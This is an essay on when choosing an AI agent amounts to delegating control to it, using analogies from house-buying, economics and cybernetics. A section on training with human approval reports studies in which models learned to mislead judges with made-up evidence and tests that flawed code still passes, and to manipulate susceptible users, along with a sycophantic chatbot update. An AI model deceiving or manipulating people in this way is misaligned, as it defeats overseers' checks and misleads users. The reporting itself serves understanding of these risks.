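The walls contain a new kind of insulation, and she would like to know how it will hold up after forty years. Even a skilled inspector can't tell her, because nobody has had it in a wall for that long. She can choose an older material or accept the risk. In other cases, the only obstacle to judging a property is that someone withholds the evidence. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI said in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

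There is also rot in one of the roof beams. Any surveyor would spot it, but she looks at the beam and doesn't recognize it because she lacks the skill. She can fix that by hiring a surveyor or learning what rot looks like. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts was the same kind of flaw, since people who could follow the argument could easily see it and the rest of us couldn't.

Finally, the builder has painted over a damp patch in the hall because buyers look there. Looking harder at the hall won't help her much, since he painted it to look good to buyers like her.

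A generator has to respond to approval to hide damp in this way. A careless builder's damp appears wherever the pipes leak, and buyers notice much of it. Suppose he builds 100 houses, 30 of them damp, and buyers notice the damp in 27. They approve the 70 dry houses and three damp ones, so about 4% of the approved houses are damp. Another builder also builds 100 houses, 30 of them damp, but he has learned from earlier sales which patches buyers notice, and he paints over those. Buyers catch only six of his damp houses and approve the other 94 houses, of which 24, or about 26%, are damp.

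In general, if a share $p$ of candidates is flawed and inspection catches a share $d$ of the flawed ones, and if sound candidates always pass, then the flawed share among those approved is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

A generator that ignores the chooser does not change $d$, but one that optimises for her approval can raise its score by lowering either $p$ or $d$. It will tend to do whichever is easier, such as painting a house rather than fixing its pipes.

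The builder could mislead buyers without intending to, simply by repeating whatever sold last year. By most accounts, Red Delicious growers kept propagating trees with redder fruit because shoppers chose red apples, and the flavour got worse. A chooser who picks the best-looking of many candidates will also pick some that only look good, such as antennas that a simulator overrates, even if the generator takes no account of what she likes. But the flaws get harder to see from one batch to the next only if her choices, or those of people like her, affect what the generator makes.

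Optimising for approval does no harm when approval is all the chooser wants, as with Dawkins's biomorphs. Lean is partly similar, because a system that does whatever it takes to get a proof past Lean's checker must produce a valid formal proof, provided the checker has no bugs. But the formal proof need not be faithful to the written one, because the checker examines only the formal one. The mismatches Bastounis and colleagues found were between the formal and written proofs.

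### Training on human approval

AI companies commonly train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training shifts the first model towards answers that the second predicts people will like. A single answer is a finished design, but it comes from a model that has been extensively trained to produce answers people like.

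Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method just described.) They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a question about a long text, or a program it had written, was correct, and compared the verdicts with the truth. After the training, people approved the outputs more often, but the models had not become better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs, which is $1 - d$ in the formula above, rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to make up or cherry-pick evidence in their answers, and to write faulty programs that still passed the tests people were likely to run.

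The judges in that study had little time, and the models were far weaker than those of 2026. More time or better tools would presumably have raised $d$. But a stronger model may be better at finding what its judges miss, so it isn't obvious whether $d$ has risen or fallen since.

Marcus Williams and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), found that a model can adapt to particular choosers. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, most of whom would not reward manipulation. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest normally, so a tester from the other 98% would have seen good answers.

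It has also happened in a released product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in trials with users before release, though a few expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

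Even when a design will not change, the chooser controls what she gets only if she can check the properties she cares about or find someone who can. The house buyer can hire a surveyor, and she can then secure a sound roof about as reliably as she can tell a good surveyor from a bad one. That may be easier than judging roofs, since surveyors have qualifications and past clients. Hiring a surveyor helps much less if the builder recommended him, or has sold enough houses to know where that surveyor looks.

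## Why choosing an agent is delegation

A surveyor reports on the roof, and the house buyer still decides whether to buy. The purchasing manager who picked one agent from a hundred has handed over more than that, because her agent will sign contracts without asking her. The argument for calling this delegation has four premises:

1. To control an outcome is to be able to settle which of the possible outcomes happens.
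2. An agent will meet situations that its chooser never considered, and she has not settled what it does in them.
3. When such a situation comes, the agent's own workings settle what it does.
4. Giving another the power to settle what one has not settled oneself is delegation.

Someone who chooses an agent therefore delegates to it the decisions in situations she never considered, and the choice alone doesn't give her control over those decisions.

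The first premise restates Dennett's definition of control, and the fourth defines delegation. "Settle" has to mean more than "cause". To settle how the company answers an offer of a three-year contract, she would have to be able to get whichever answer she wanted by picking an agent that would give it. She would need to know which of the hundred agents would sign.

The second premise would be too strong if "considered" meant thinking of each case separately. If the manager knows that the software rejects every contract longer than twelve months, she has settled how it will answer the three-year offer, even if she never thought of one. In the same way, an engineer who knows how much weight a bridge can carry has dealt with the marathon. The cases left unsettled are those that the agent's known properties don't cover, such as a twelve-month contract with a ruinous penalty for leaving early.

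The manager acquired her agent to choose between signing and refusing when an offer arrived. The fourth premise concerns this kind of power to choose, and she has given it away even if every contract turns out well. The third premise might seem to make Thompson's evolved circuit a case of delegation too, since its own workings determined that its output would waver when he warmed it to 43 °C. But he wanted the circuit to tell two tones apart, and the wavering was a fault, so he had not delegated anything to it.

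### A fixed policy already contains its answers

A more serious objection starts from the fact that the agent's file no longer changes. Apart from any randomness in how the network runs, the file already determined the answer to the three-year offer on the day the manager chose it. According to this objection, she therefore chose all the agent's answers when she chose the file.

This is correct about what her choice fixed. Suppose 60 of the hundred agents would sign the contract and 40 would refuse. Her pick determines whether the company signs. But if she can't tell the 60 from the 40, and nothing in her test favours either group, she has a 40% chance of a refusal whether or not she wants one. In much the same way, someone who picks one of a hundred sealed envelopes and promises to obey the letter inside has fixed what he will do without deciding it.

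Choosing a policy can amount to choosing its responses, but only those the chooser can find out about. A manager can read a simple rule for reordering paper, work out what it would do in any case she thinks of, and reject it if she dislikes the result, so choosing that rule delegates very little. With a neural network, she would have to think of situations and run it on them to find out how it responds, and there are far too many possible histories to try them all.

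### Instructions sent in advance

Sometimes distance or delay leaves no alternative to delegation. In the fourth chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins borrows an example from *A for Andromeda*, a science-fiction story by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot. In Dawkins's telling, beings 200 light years away want to extend their influence to other worlds. They can't travel that far, and they would wait 400 years for each reply by radio. So they broadcast instructions for a computer, which scientists on Earth build. The computer nearly takes over before the hero destroys it.

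Dawkins asks in what sense the Andromedans were manipulating events on Earth. They couldn't steer the computer from moment to moment. They wouldn't learn that anyone had built it for another 200 years, and it couldn't consult them about hard decisions, so they had to put all its instructions into the program beforehand. They also didn't know who would receive the signal, so the program had to work on any planet whose inhabitants could build the computer.

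Dawkins argues that the same kind of time lag explains why animals have brains. Genes affect the world by controlling how cells make proteins. Building an embryo that way can take months, but a mouse has a fraction of a second to escape an owl, so genes can only contribute beforehand, by helping to build a nervous system that will react by itself. Dawkins compares this to programming a computer to play chess. The programmer can't store the right reply to every position, because there are too many, and he can't touch the controls during the game. He puts in some specific knowledge and some general strategy and then lets the program play.

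Genes don't want anything and natural selection has no foresight, so talk of genes giving instructions is shorthand, but the comparison helps in thinking about how delegation grows. On Dawkins's account, brains took over more of the policy decisions as they got better at learning and at simulating what might happen. If this went on long enough, the genes' only instruction would be to do whatever seems best for keeping them going. Dawkins says no species has reached that point. But people already act against their genes' "interests" in some ways, such as by using contraception, an everyday example Dawkins later gave.

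The manager works in the same building as her agent and can talk to it whenever she likes, so her time lag comes from how long she takes to think. If the agent receives 2,000 quotes a day and she would need five minutes to judge each one, answering them all herself would take about 167 hours a day.

### The sleeper and the robot

Nobody chose whether to give animals brains or something simpler, but Dennett imagines someone who does have to make such a choice, in a thought experiment he describes as a variation on Dawkins's picture. This person wants to experience the 25th century, and the only way to get there is to sleep in a hibernation capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than 400 years. The sleeper's children and grandchildren will be long dead by then, and he can't assume that his later descendants will take much interest in him.

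He could build a fixed installation at the best site he can find, one with a good supply of water, sunlight and whatever else the capsule needs. Or he could put the capsule inside a giant robot that moves out of danger and finds new sources of energy. Dennett compares the first strategy to a plant's and the second to an animal's.

The installation can't move if someone decides to build a freeway through it. The robot can move, but it needs some sort of vision, and it has to recognise energy sources, anticipate dangers and make plans as circumstances change. If other people have had the same idea, it will also have to compete with their robots for fuel and lubricants, or work out when an alliance would be useful. Its builder will be unconscious throughout, so he must "cede fine-grained real-time control" to it before he goes to sleep.

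The robot will derive goals of its own from the task of keeping him alive, and some of these may take it far away on projects that last a century. Even if he does his best to design it well, some of the projects may be foolish. While he sleeps, another robot might even persuade it to put some other purpose ahead of its mission.

Dennett tells this story as part of an argument about whether a machine's internal states can have their own meaning or only the meaning its makers give them. The sleeper has the same practical problem whether the robot really decides or only behaves as if it does, because either way he doesn't choose where it goes in 2250.

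Nor is the installation safe just because he can inspect every pipe. Suppose each year brings a 0.5% chance of something that ruins the site, such as the freeway. The chance that the installation survives for 400 years is

$$0.995^{400} \approx 0.13$$

Now suppose the robot can avoid such things but has a 0.1% chance each year of making a fatal mistake. Its chance of reaching 2401 is

$$0.999^{400} \approx 0.67$$

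With these made-up numbers, he is about five times as likely to wake up if he chooses the robot. He could predict the installation's behavior far better, since it would stay where he put it, but that won't help him when the bulldozers arrive. He could reasonably choose the robot and accept that he will have no say in most of what happens to him on the way.

### Deciding now or deciding later

Companies make a milder version of this choice whenever they hire someone. The economist Herbert Simon (1991) pointed out that most people in a modern economy are employees, and that it isn't obvious why they don't all work as independent contractors. In one of his examples, economists assume that purchasing agents trade on the firm's behalf, though the agents' own interests might be quite different.

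Simon (1951) compares two kinds of contract in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*. In a sales contract, the parties agree now on exactly what one will do for the other. In an employment contract, the worker agrees to let the boss choose the tasks later, within limits. A company that hires a painter to paint the hall blue by Friday has a sales contract. If it employs him for the year, it can tell him each morning what to paint.

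An employment contract lets the boss wait for more information before deciding what work to order. MacLeod (2014) explains in *The Empirical Implications of the Grossman-Hart Model* that Simon thought this could be cheaper than planning for every possibility. A sales contract is less flexible and may turn out to specify the wrong thing. Under an employment contract, however, the boss may order work without considering how unpleasant it is for the worker. Simon's remedy was to limit the boss's orders to what he called the worker's "area of acceptance", so the painter might agree to paint any wall but not the roof.

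Chaserant (2010) describes Simon's employment contract as an ordinary purchase of labour combined with a call option, a right to buy something later at a price agreed now. The boss pays for the right to choose the tasks later. Such an option is worth most to someone who will know more later and will be there to use it, but the sleeper will not be there.

Someone who chooses an agent needs a third arrangement, in which the other party chooses later. *Employee or Contractor?* (Raith 2023) extends Simon's model to include it by letting the employer delegate the choice of tasks to the employee. This is efficient when the tasks differ more in what they cost the worker than in what they are worth to the employer, since the worker knows his own costs. The employer may still prefer to keep the choice for herself, because the worker has to earn enough to make the job worth keeping, which limits how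 much she can cut his pay in return for the freedom.

Software isn't paid a wage and has no preference among suppliers, so Raith's reasons apply only partly to the purchasing agent. The main reason to delegate to the agent is that it will be available, with the relevant facts, when an offer arrives, and the manager may not be.

MacLeod recounts a well-known criticism of Simon's model, that the parties to a contract can always agree to change it. If the company no longer wants the hall blue, it can offer the painter a little more to paint it green. If the model allows renegotiation and renegotiating costs nothing, it doesn't matter which contract they started with. Raith likewise doubts that bosses adapt to change better than markets do. An independent IT specialist will work on the client's database instead of her website if that is what she needs that week, although he may refuse or charge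 more. These points are persuasive when both parties can talk as soon as something changes. But renegotiation doesn't help someone who is asleep until 2401, and it helps the manager only with offers that stay open long enough for her to hear about them.

### How reliable the agent has to be

A small example shows when delegation is worth it. Suppose the manager is deciding how to handle one kind of future offer. A standing order with a fixed supplier pays her company 6, in thousands of dollars, whatever happens. This is the fixed design. An agent earns 10 if it acts as she would want, and loses 10 if it doesn't. If $p$ is the probability that it acts as she would want, then on average the agent does better than the standing order when

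$$10p - 10(1-p) > 6, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.8$$

The agent has to be right more than 80% of the time. If a failure costs 100 instead of 10, the condition becomes

$$10p - 100(1-p) > 6, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{106}{110} \approx 0.964$$

More generally, if a failure costs $L$, the agent may fail with a probability of at most

$$1 - p < \frac{4}{10 + L}$$

If a failure costs 10, the manager can tolerate one failure in five. If it costs 100, the limit is roughly one in 27, and at 1,000 it is roughly one in 250. The 4 in the numerator is how much more a successful agent earns than the standing order, so a better fixed design also lowers the failure rate the manager can tolerate.

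She could also make the decision herself. Suppose she always gets the full 10 when she decides, but the time she spends is worth 3. That leaves 7, which is better than the standing order, and the agent that can lose 10 now has to be right more than 85% of the time to be worth using. But if half the offers lapse before she gets to them and a lapsed offer earns nothing, she gets an average of 5, or 2 after subtracting the value of her time, and would be better off with the standing order.

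These are averages, and a company that couldn't survive a loss of 100 should require a success probability above 96.4%. That probability also has to be the agent's success rate in the situations it will meet, which nobody knows when choosing. Even when the agent is the better choice on average, the manager doesn't control the individual contracts. An agent that is right 90% of the time earns 8 on average when failures cost 10, but she has no say in which contracts go wrong.

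### The right to decide and the power to decide

The manager might try to get the benefits of both arrangements by letting the agent recommend contracts and keeping the right to overrule it. This may preserve less control than it appears to. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They note that shareholders have limited control over their board and that top executives may dominate the board. Those executives often approve whatever projects the divisions send up.

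In their model, a principal hires an agent to look into several possible projects. At least one project would be very bad for each of them, and before anyone investigates, the projects all look alike. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and the agent does so with probability $e$. If she is informed, she picks her favourite and gets $B$. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which gives her an average of $\alpha B$. The number $\alpha$ measures how far their interests agree. In the simplest version, it is the probability that they have the same favourite. She approves his recommendation because it is probably fine, whereas a project she picked blindly could be terrible. If neither of them is informed, nothing happens. Leaving out the cost of her own research, she can expect

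$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

Suppose the manager has time to research one offer in ten, so that $E = 0.1$. Her agent successfully researches nine in ten, and it wants what she wants seven times out of ten. She makes the real decision in 10% of cases. In another 81% she signs what the agent recommends, and in the remaining 9% neither knows enough to act. Her expected payoff is

$$0.1B + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.7B = 0.667B$$

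If she gave the agent the formal right to decide as well, its choice would stand whenever it was informed, and she would choose only when she was informed and it wasn't. She would then expect

$$0.9 \times 0.7B + 0.1 \times 0.1B = 0.64B$$

Her right to overrule the agent is worth the difference, which is less than 3% of $B$. She can raise that value by learning about more of the offers, but then she has to do much of the work she bought the agent to avoid.

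Urgency and overload both reduce $E$. Aghion and Tirole mention thesis examiners who get involved only once the thesis is finished, when they usually have to accept it. Closer checking also has a drawback in their model, since an agent who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. It isn't clear that this loss of effort applies to a purchasing program, but the model's point about information does apply, because it depends only on what each party knows at the time of the decision.

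They also say that a principal might raise $\alpha$ by recruiting and training her staff carefully. The manager could do the same by choosing well from the hundred agents. With an agent that agreed with her 95% of the time, her expected payoff would rise from $0.667B$ to about $0.87B$. The agent would still make the real decision in 81% of cases.

### Trusting an agent one can't predict

If the manager could foresee everything the agent would do, most of these difficulties would disappear. But she would also have much less use for it, because she could write down its responses in advance and have a simple program carry them out. She might still want the agent for its speed, but not for its judgement.

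*Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 technical report by Fallenstein and Soares, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies an extreme form of this problem. It asks how an AI system that improves itself could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than it is. If the system could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as intelligent as they are, so it has to reason about them more abstractly. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who noticed a similar difficulty in writing about characters cleverer than himself.

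People have managed this kind of reasoning in simple cases. An online article, also called *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers didn't know what moves it would make or how he would reply. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and doing so effectively. Much like a bridge's load limit, this belief covered a great many cases that no one had examined. It helped that the programmers had written the search themselves and that the rules of chess define winning exactly, advantages the manager doesn't have.

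Even in an idealised setting, abstract trust is hard to justify completely. Fallenstein and Soares review work on agents that take an action only after proving, in some formal system $T$, that the action is safe. Suppose such an agent wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same $T$. It would like to reason that the successor will do only what $T$ proves safe, and so whatever it does will be safe. For each action $a$, this requires $T$ to prove

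$$\text{if } T \text{ proves that } a \text{ is safe, then } a \text{ is safe}$$

According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, $T$ can prove such a statement only if it can already prove that $a$ is safe. The agent would therefore have to prove each of the successor's possible actions safe individually, which is what it was trying to avoid. Some approaches partly get around the problem, such as giving the successor a weaker formal system, but repeating this makes each successor weaker than the last.

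Fallenstein and Soares think real systems are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs. The manager doesn't need a proof either, since in the example above she needed a probability above 80%. But she needs a reason to believe that probability holds for offers she can't foresee, and the theorem makes it harder to expect that reason to come from a purely logical guarantee.

### Can one delegate and stay in control?

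People often delegate without losing control in any ordinary sense, as a passenger does with her chauffeur. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a similar idea in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which deals mainly with weapons and self-driving cars. They set two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible.

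Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. A soldier who presses a button to approve targets he has no time to check may satisfy neither, even though he is "in the loop".

Suppose the manager's agent decides much as she would, signing long contracts when they protect the company's supplies and refusing them when the supplier looks close to bankruptcy. Suppose also that she understands what the agent can do and answers for the results. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, she could then have meaningful control over contracts she has never seen. This is a reasonable use of "control", and it is compatible with the four premises, which concern only what the choice itself gives her.

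The agent she picks may track her reasons, but she can't rely on it to do so in situations she hasn't considered unless she has evidence that covers them. Tracing doesn't supply that evidence. It can identify who must answer for a bad contract without giving that person any way to get a better one.

Her reasons can also change, for instance if she comes to prefer local suppliers. An agent that had tracked her reasons would then no longer do so, even though its weights were the same, unless she told it about the change and it acted on what she said.

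## How much one choice leaves open

The manager chose one agent, which will make thousands of decisions. We can use *bits* to estimate how many of those decisions her choice could have settled. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose the developer offers her 1,024 agents instead of a hundred, which makes the arithmetic easier. She could tell an assistant which one she wants by answering questions. Is it among the first 512? Is it in the first half of those? Each answer halves the list, and after ten answers one agent remains, so her choice is worth

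$$\log_2 1024 = 10 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose the agent will meet 1,000 different situations, and in each it can accept, refuse, haggle or ask for more time. Picking one of four actions takes two yes-or-no answers, or two bits, so specifying the whole policy takes 2,000 bits. The manager supplied at most 10. The generator supplied the rest when it produced these 1,024 policies out of the $4^{1000}$ possible.

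By Dennett's standard, she controls the agent's responses if she can get whichever ones she wants. To have that freedom in five situations, she would need a list with an agent for every combination of responses, which means $4^5 = 1{,}024$ agents. So even the best possible list lets her choose freely in only five situations, and in the other 995 she has to accept whatever responses come with the agent she picked.

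Ten bits is also an upper limit. If half the agents pass her test and she picks one of those at random, her test accounts for only one of the ten bits, and the rest come from the random pick.

Often she doesn't need a particular policy, only an acceptable one, and that takes fewer bits. Suppose one in every thousand agents from this generator would refuse all ruinous contracts, and she could somehow recognise such an agent. Her list would then include at least one with probability

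$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64$$

If only one in a million would do so, the probability falls to about 0.1%. In general, if each of $N$ candidates has a property with probability $q$, the one she chooses has it with probability at most $Nq$, however good her tests are.

### The penny stamp

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In an exercise in his textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. Treated as 15,000 printed dots, each at one of ten intensities, the stamp takes about 49,800 bits to specify. But the Queen picked it from three submitted forms, and specifying that choice takes about 1.6 bits. Ashby asks the reader to explain the difference.

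He explains that the amount of selection depends on what someone selects from. In his example, two prisoners' wives each receive the message "I am well". One husband could have said he was ill, but the other's captors allow no other message, so his wife learns only that he is alive. Similarly, the Queen selected from three stamps, while the people who drew them selected from an enormous number of possible pictures.

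The stamp also shows that a choice made with few bits isn't necessarily delegation, because the Queen could see the whole stamp before approving it and could have refused it over any part. NASA's engineers supplied far fewer bits than it takes to describe a bent wire, and they still got a good antenna. The manager should worry about the bits of her agent's policy that she has neither supplied nor examined. If she tests the agent in 50 of the 1,000 situations, she sees 100 bits and takes the other 1,900 on trust.

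### Ashby's law

Ashby used *variety* to mean the number of possibilities someone can distinguish, or that number expressed in bits. He used a game to explain how variety relates to control. One player, D (for disturbance), picks a row of the table below. A second player, R (for regulator), sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
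| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always get *a* by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R can get *b* or *c* just as reliably, which Ashby calls complete control of the outcome. But if R has to play α every time, D determines the outcome.

Ashby's *law of requisite variety* generalises this. Suppose that no column contains the same outcome twice. If $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the varieties of the disturbances, the regulator's moves and the outcomes, all in bits, then

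$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

With 1,000 possible disturbances and four possible moves, for example, R can't get the number of different outcomes below 250. If outcomes repeat within columns, R can use fewer moves. A bridge doesn't need different responses to a crowd of marathon runners and a herd of cattle that weigh the same.

The manager makes her choice before any supplier calls, so it can't vary with what the supplier offers. In Ashby's game, therefore, the agent, not the manager, is R. But Ashby adds a controller, C, who tells R which outcome to aim for. If R always succeeds, C has complete control over the outcome without ever seeing what D does. The manager could be C if the agent accepts new targets from her and reliably achieves them, but her choice of agent puts her in that position only if she can recognise such an agent.

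### Selecting something that selects

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) proposed to get past the limits of human intelligence by selecting in two stages, where a person first selects something that then makes the further selections. For example, a gardener picks a sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil. Similarly, a company's directors appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the staff.

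The second stage can involve much more selection than the first. In one of Ashby's examples, he chooses to ring one of two plumbers, Green rather than Brown, which is a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a choice of 15.6 bits. In a larger example from *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a water bath's temperature needs correcting, up or down, 100 times a day, which comes to 36,500 one-bit decisions a year. If the owner can build a thermostat using 1,000 bits of selection, he amplifies his selection about 36 times over that year.

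The additional bits must have a source. Ashby compares the process to a crane, which lifts much more than its driver could because it burns coal. The thermostat gets information about the temperature from the water. In another of his examples, a man picks a voltage stabiliser from a catalogue of three, and the stabiliser then deals with hundreds of fluctuations a second. Ashby acknowledges that the man depends heavily on the manufacturer's skill.

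Ashby mostly described this as an extension of the designer's power. He thought that a crane's designer should remember where the energy comes from, but that its user should treat the amplification as real. But in his proposal the machine also rejects one state after another "without further reference to the designer", and he says that the designer has selected the final result only "in a sense". Krippendorff points out, in a dictionary entry on intelligence amplifiers, that the designer doesn't have to know all the alternatives the machine will choose among. So the designer controls the conditions the result has to meet, and the machine chooses among the results that meet them.

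This works well for a water bath, because nobody minds how the water stays warm. But Ashby wanted to use such machines on society. He suggested asking for an organisation that would be stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. The machine would keep changing things until all three conditions held, and then it would stop. A permanent night-time curfew might satisfy the condition on crime, and none of the three conditions rules it out. The people who set the conditions would have left the decision about a curfew to the machine without realising it.

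Ashby argued that Hitler had only one man's power to regulate Germany, although people commonly called his control total. He added that this claim would have to be tested in the future. A dictator can set off a vast amount of selection by appointing ministers who appoint officials, but by Ashby's count the ministers and officials do nearly all of it.

### When a few tests settle the rest

The figure of 1,990 bits assumes that an agent's response in one situation gives no information about its response in another. This assumption is rarely true, and the best objection to the counting argument begins from this problem.

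Suppose a piece of software sees a price between £1 and £1,000, in whole pounds, and either buys or doesn't. An arbitrary policy for all 1,000 prices takes 1,000 bits to specify. But if the generator produces only rules of the form "buy at or below some limit", there are just 1,001 possible rules, including the one that never buys, so a list of 1,024 candidates can contain them all. The manager can get whichever limit she wants. She can also find any candidate's limit, and therefore its response to every price, with ten tests, by trying £500 first and then halving the remaining range each time.

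Ashby called this kind of regularity a *constraint*. British traffic lights have three lamps, which could show eight combinations, but they use only four. A constraint may make an apparently impossible task manageable for someone who can regulate against only a few possibilities. In his paper on the amplifier, Ashby adds that where a small change in one thing makes only a small change in another, a few samples can stand in for the rest.

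We also have some reason to expect regularity from neural networks. When Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave small networks random weights, the networks computed simple functions far more often than complicated ones (*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, 2018).

So the objection is right that 1,990 can be far too high an estimate of what is left open. But whoever or whatever restricted the generator to rules with a single price limit settled 990 of the 1,000 bits, and so has most of the control. For example, a manager who wants to buy cheaply except when a price is suspiciously low won't find that policy among the 1,024 candidates.

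Sometimes the chooser is also the person who narrows the options, as when NASA's engineers limited their search to single wires. If the manager herself asks for rules with one price limit, she settles 990 bits by asking and the last ten by choosing. In other cases, someone else narrows the options. Ashby describes a husband who decides that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and lets his wife choose among the cars below that price. A manager who buys from a software firm may be in the wife's position, though she can at least ask the firm to change the limits.

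Sometimes nobody controls a regularity in how a system behaves. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed people and image classifiers pictures such as one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People mostly went by shape, while the networks mostly went by texture. Both rules usually give the same answer for ordinary photographs, so testing on those wouldn't have revealed which one a network used. The networks' developers hadn't chosen texture, and developers can't control a tendency they don't know about. Geirhos and colleagues then retrained networks on pictures with altered textures, and these networks relied more on shape. The discovery therefore gave the researchers some control over a regularity that nobody had controlled before.

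Regularity also varies by subject. Ashby pointed out that chess is unusually irregular, because the value of a position can jump at any step as a rook moves up the board one square at a time. Purchasing may be somewhere in between. An agent's response to a 3% discount probably helps a lot in predicting its response to a 4% discount, but not much in predicting what it will do when a supplier offers to settle a lawsuit.

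### From a thermostat to a system that learns

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, places computer systems on a continuum. It starts with a fixed procedure, followed by a policy with adjustable settings, then a planner, and ends with an "open-ended policy generator" that works out new courses of action from goals stated in ordinary language. Each step moves more of the decisions from when people design the system to when it runs. Foster argues that people can inspect a fixed policy before they use it, but with an open-ended policy generator they can inspect only the generator beforehand.

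The position on this continuum is informative, but it leaves out some of what a chooser needs to know. Five features make choosing a system more like delegation:

- It meets a wide variety of situations, so there are more responses to settle.
- It is opaque, so the chooser can't work out its responses in advance.
- It learns, so responses that she has examined may change.
- It influences its own later circumstances, so the situations in her tests may not be the ones it goes on to create.
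- It is hard to recall, so she can't undo a bad choice.

The table gives rough ratings for seven cases.

| | Variety | Opacity | Learning | Influence on its own circumstances | Difficulty of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | low | low | none | simple | low |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | high | low | none | moderate | low |
| Chess program | high | high | none | high, within the game | low |
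| Organism released for pest control | high | high | some, and it evolves | high | very high |
| Language model that only answers questions | very high | high | none | slight | usually low |
| The same model with tools and memory | very high | high | through its notes | high | moderate |
| System that learns in use | very high | high | continual | high | moderate to high |

Adding up a row would be misleading, because a favourable rating in one column can make up for a bad one in another.

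Something that acts continually isn't much of a delegate if it only applies one simple rule. The thermostat acts 36,500 times a year, more often than many agents, but all its actions follow from a rule such as "heat below 36 °C, stop above 37", and its owner knows what it will do at any temperature.

The scheduling rule is a harder case because it deals with a great many different situations. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to computer programs, runs the changed programs and keeps those that score well. One of its results helps decide which machine in Google's data centres should run each new job. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The rule gives each machine the score

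$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and a higher score makes the machine a better place for the job. Suppose a job needs two processors and 8 GB of memory. One machine has 10 processors and 40 GB free, so $c$ and $m$ are both 0.2 and the score is −2.4. Another has four processors and 80 GB free, so $c$ is 0.5, $m$ is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The rule ranks the first machine higher. Putting the job on the second would leave it with 72 GB of free memory but only two free processors, and much of that memory might go to waste.

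Engineers don't decide where each job goes, but they can read the rule's few lines of code and work out how it would rank the machines for any job. Google said it preferred this code to a neural network partly because its engineers could understand, predict and debug it. The rule ranks only machines that the rest of the scheduler has already found able to run the job, which limits the damage from a bad ranking. But engineers can't tell from the rule alone how full the data centres will be after a month, because each placement changes the space left for later jobs. Google tested the rule on a simulation of past workloads and then measured its effect in use, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

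A programmer can also read a chess program's code, but, as with Deep Blue, the only practical way to learn its next move is to run it. On Foster's continuum it is a planner. It is much more opaque than the scheduling rule, but few people would worry about using it, because its actions are confined to the board and their effects end with the game.

Releasing an organism may be impossible to undo. In 1935, scientists working for Queensland's sugar industry imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii, bred them and released the young to eat the beetles damaging the cane. The toads did little to control the beetles. They multiplied, poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them and spread across northern Australia, where toads at the front of the invasion have evolved longer legs. None of this required planning. A toad's reactions are fairly simple, so it would sit low on a continuum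 like Foster's, but releasing toads gave away more control than installing a very clever chess program does. The scientists could have examined each toad thoroughly without learning what millions of its descendants would do.

Some pest controllers release sterile insects, which can't establish a lasting population. Male screwworm flies sterilized with radiation mate without producing viable offspring and die within weeks. Nobody can predict or direct where each fly goes, but people can end the release just by not producing more flies.

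A language model that only answers questions is about as opaque as anything in the table, and people can ask it almost anything. Foster doesn't count it as an agent, because it has no memory and pursues no goals from one exchange to the next. Each answer is a finished text, and the person who asked can read it before deciding what to do. If she checks the answers, she delegates only the writing, but if she pastes them unread into the company's contracts, she delegates the decision too. The company that runs the model can withdraw it quickly, unless it has published the weights and other people have copied them.

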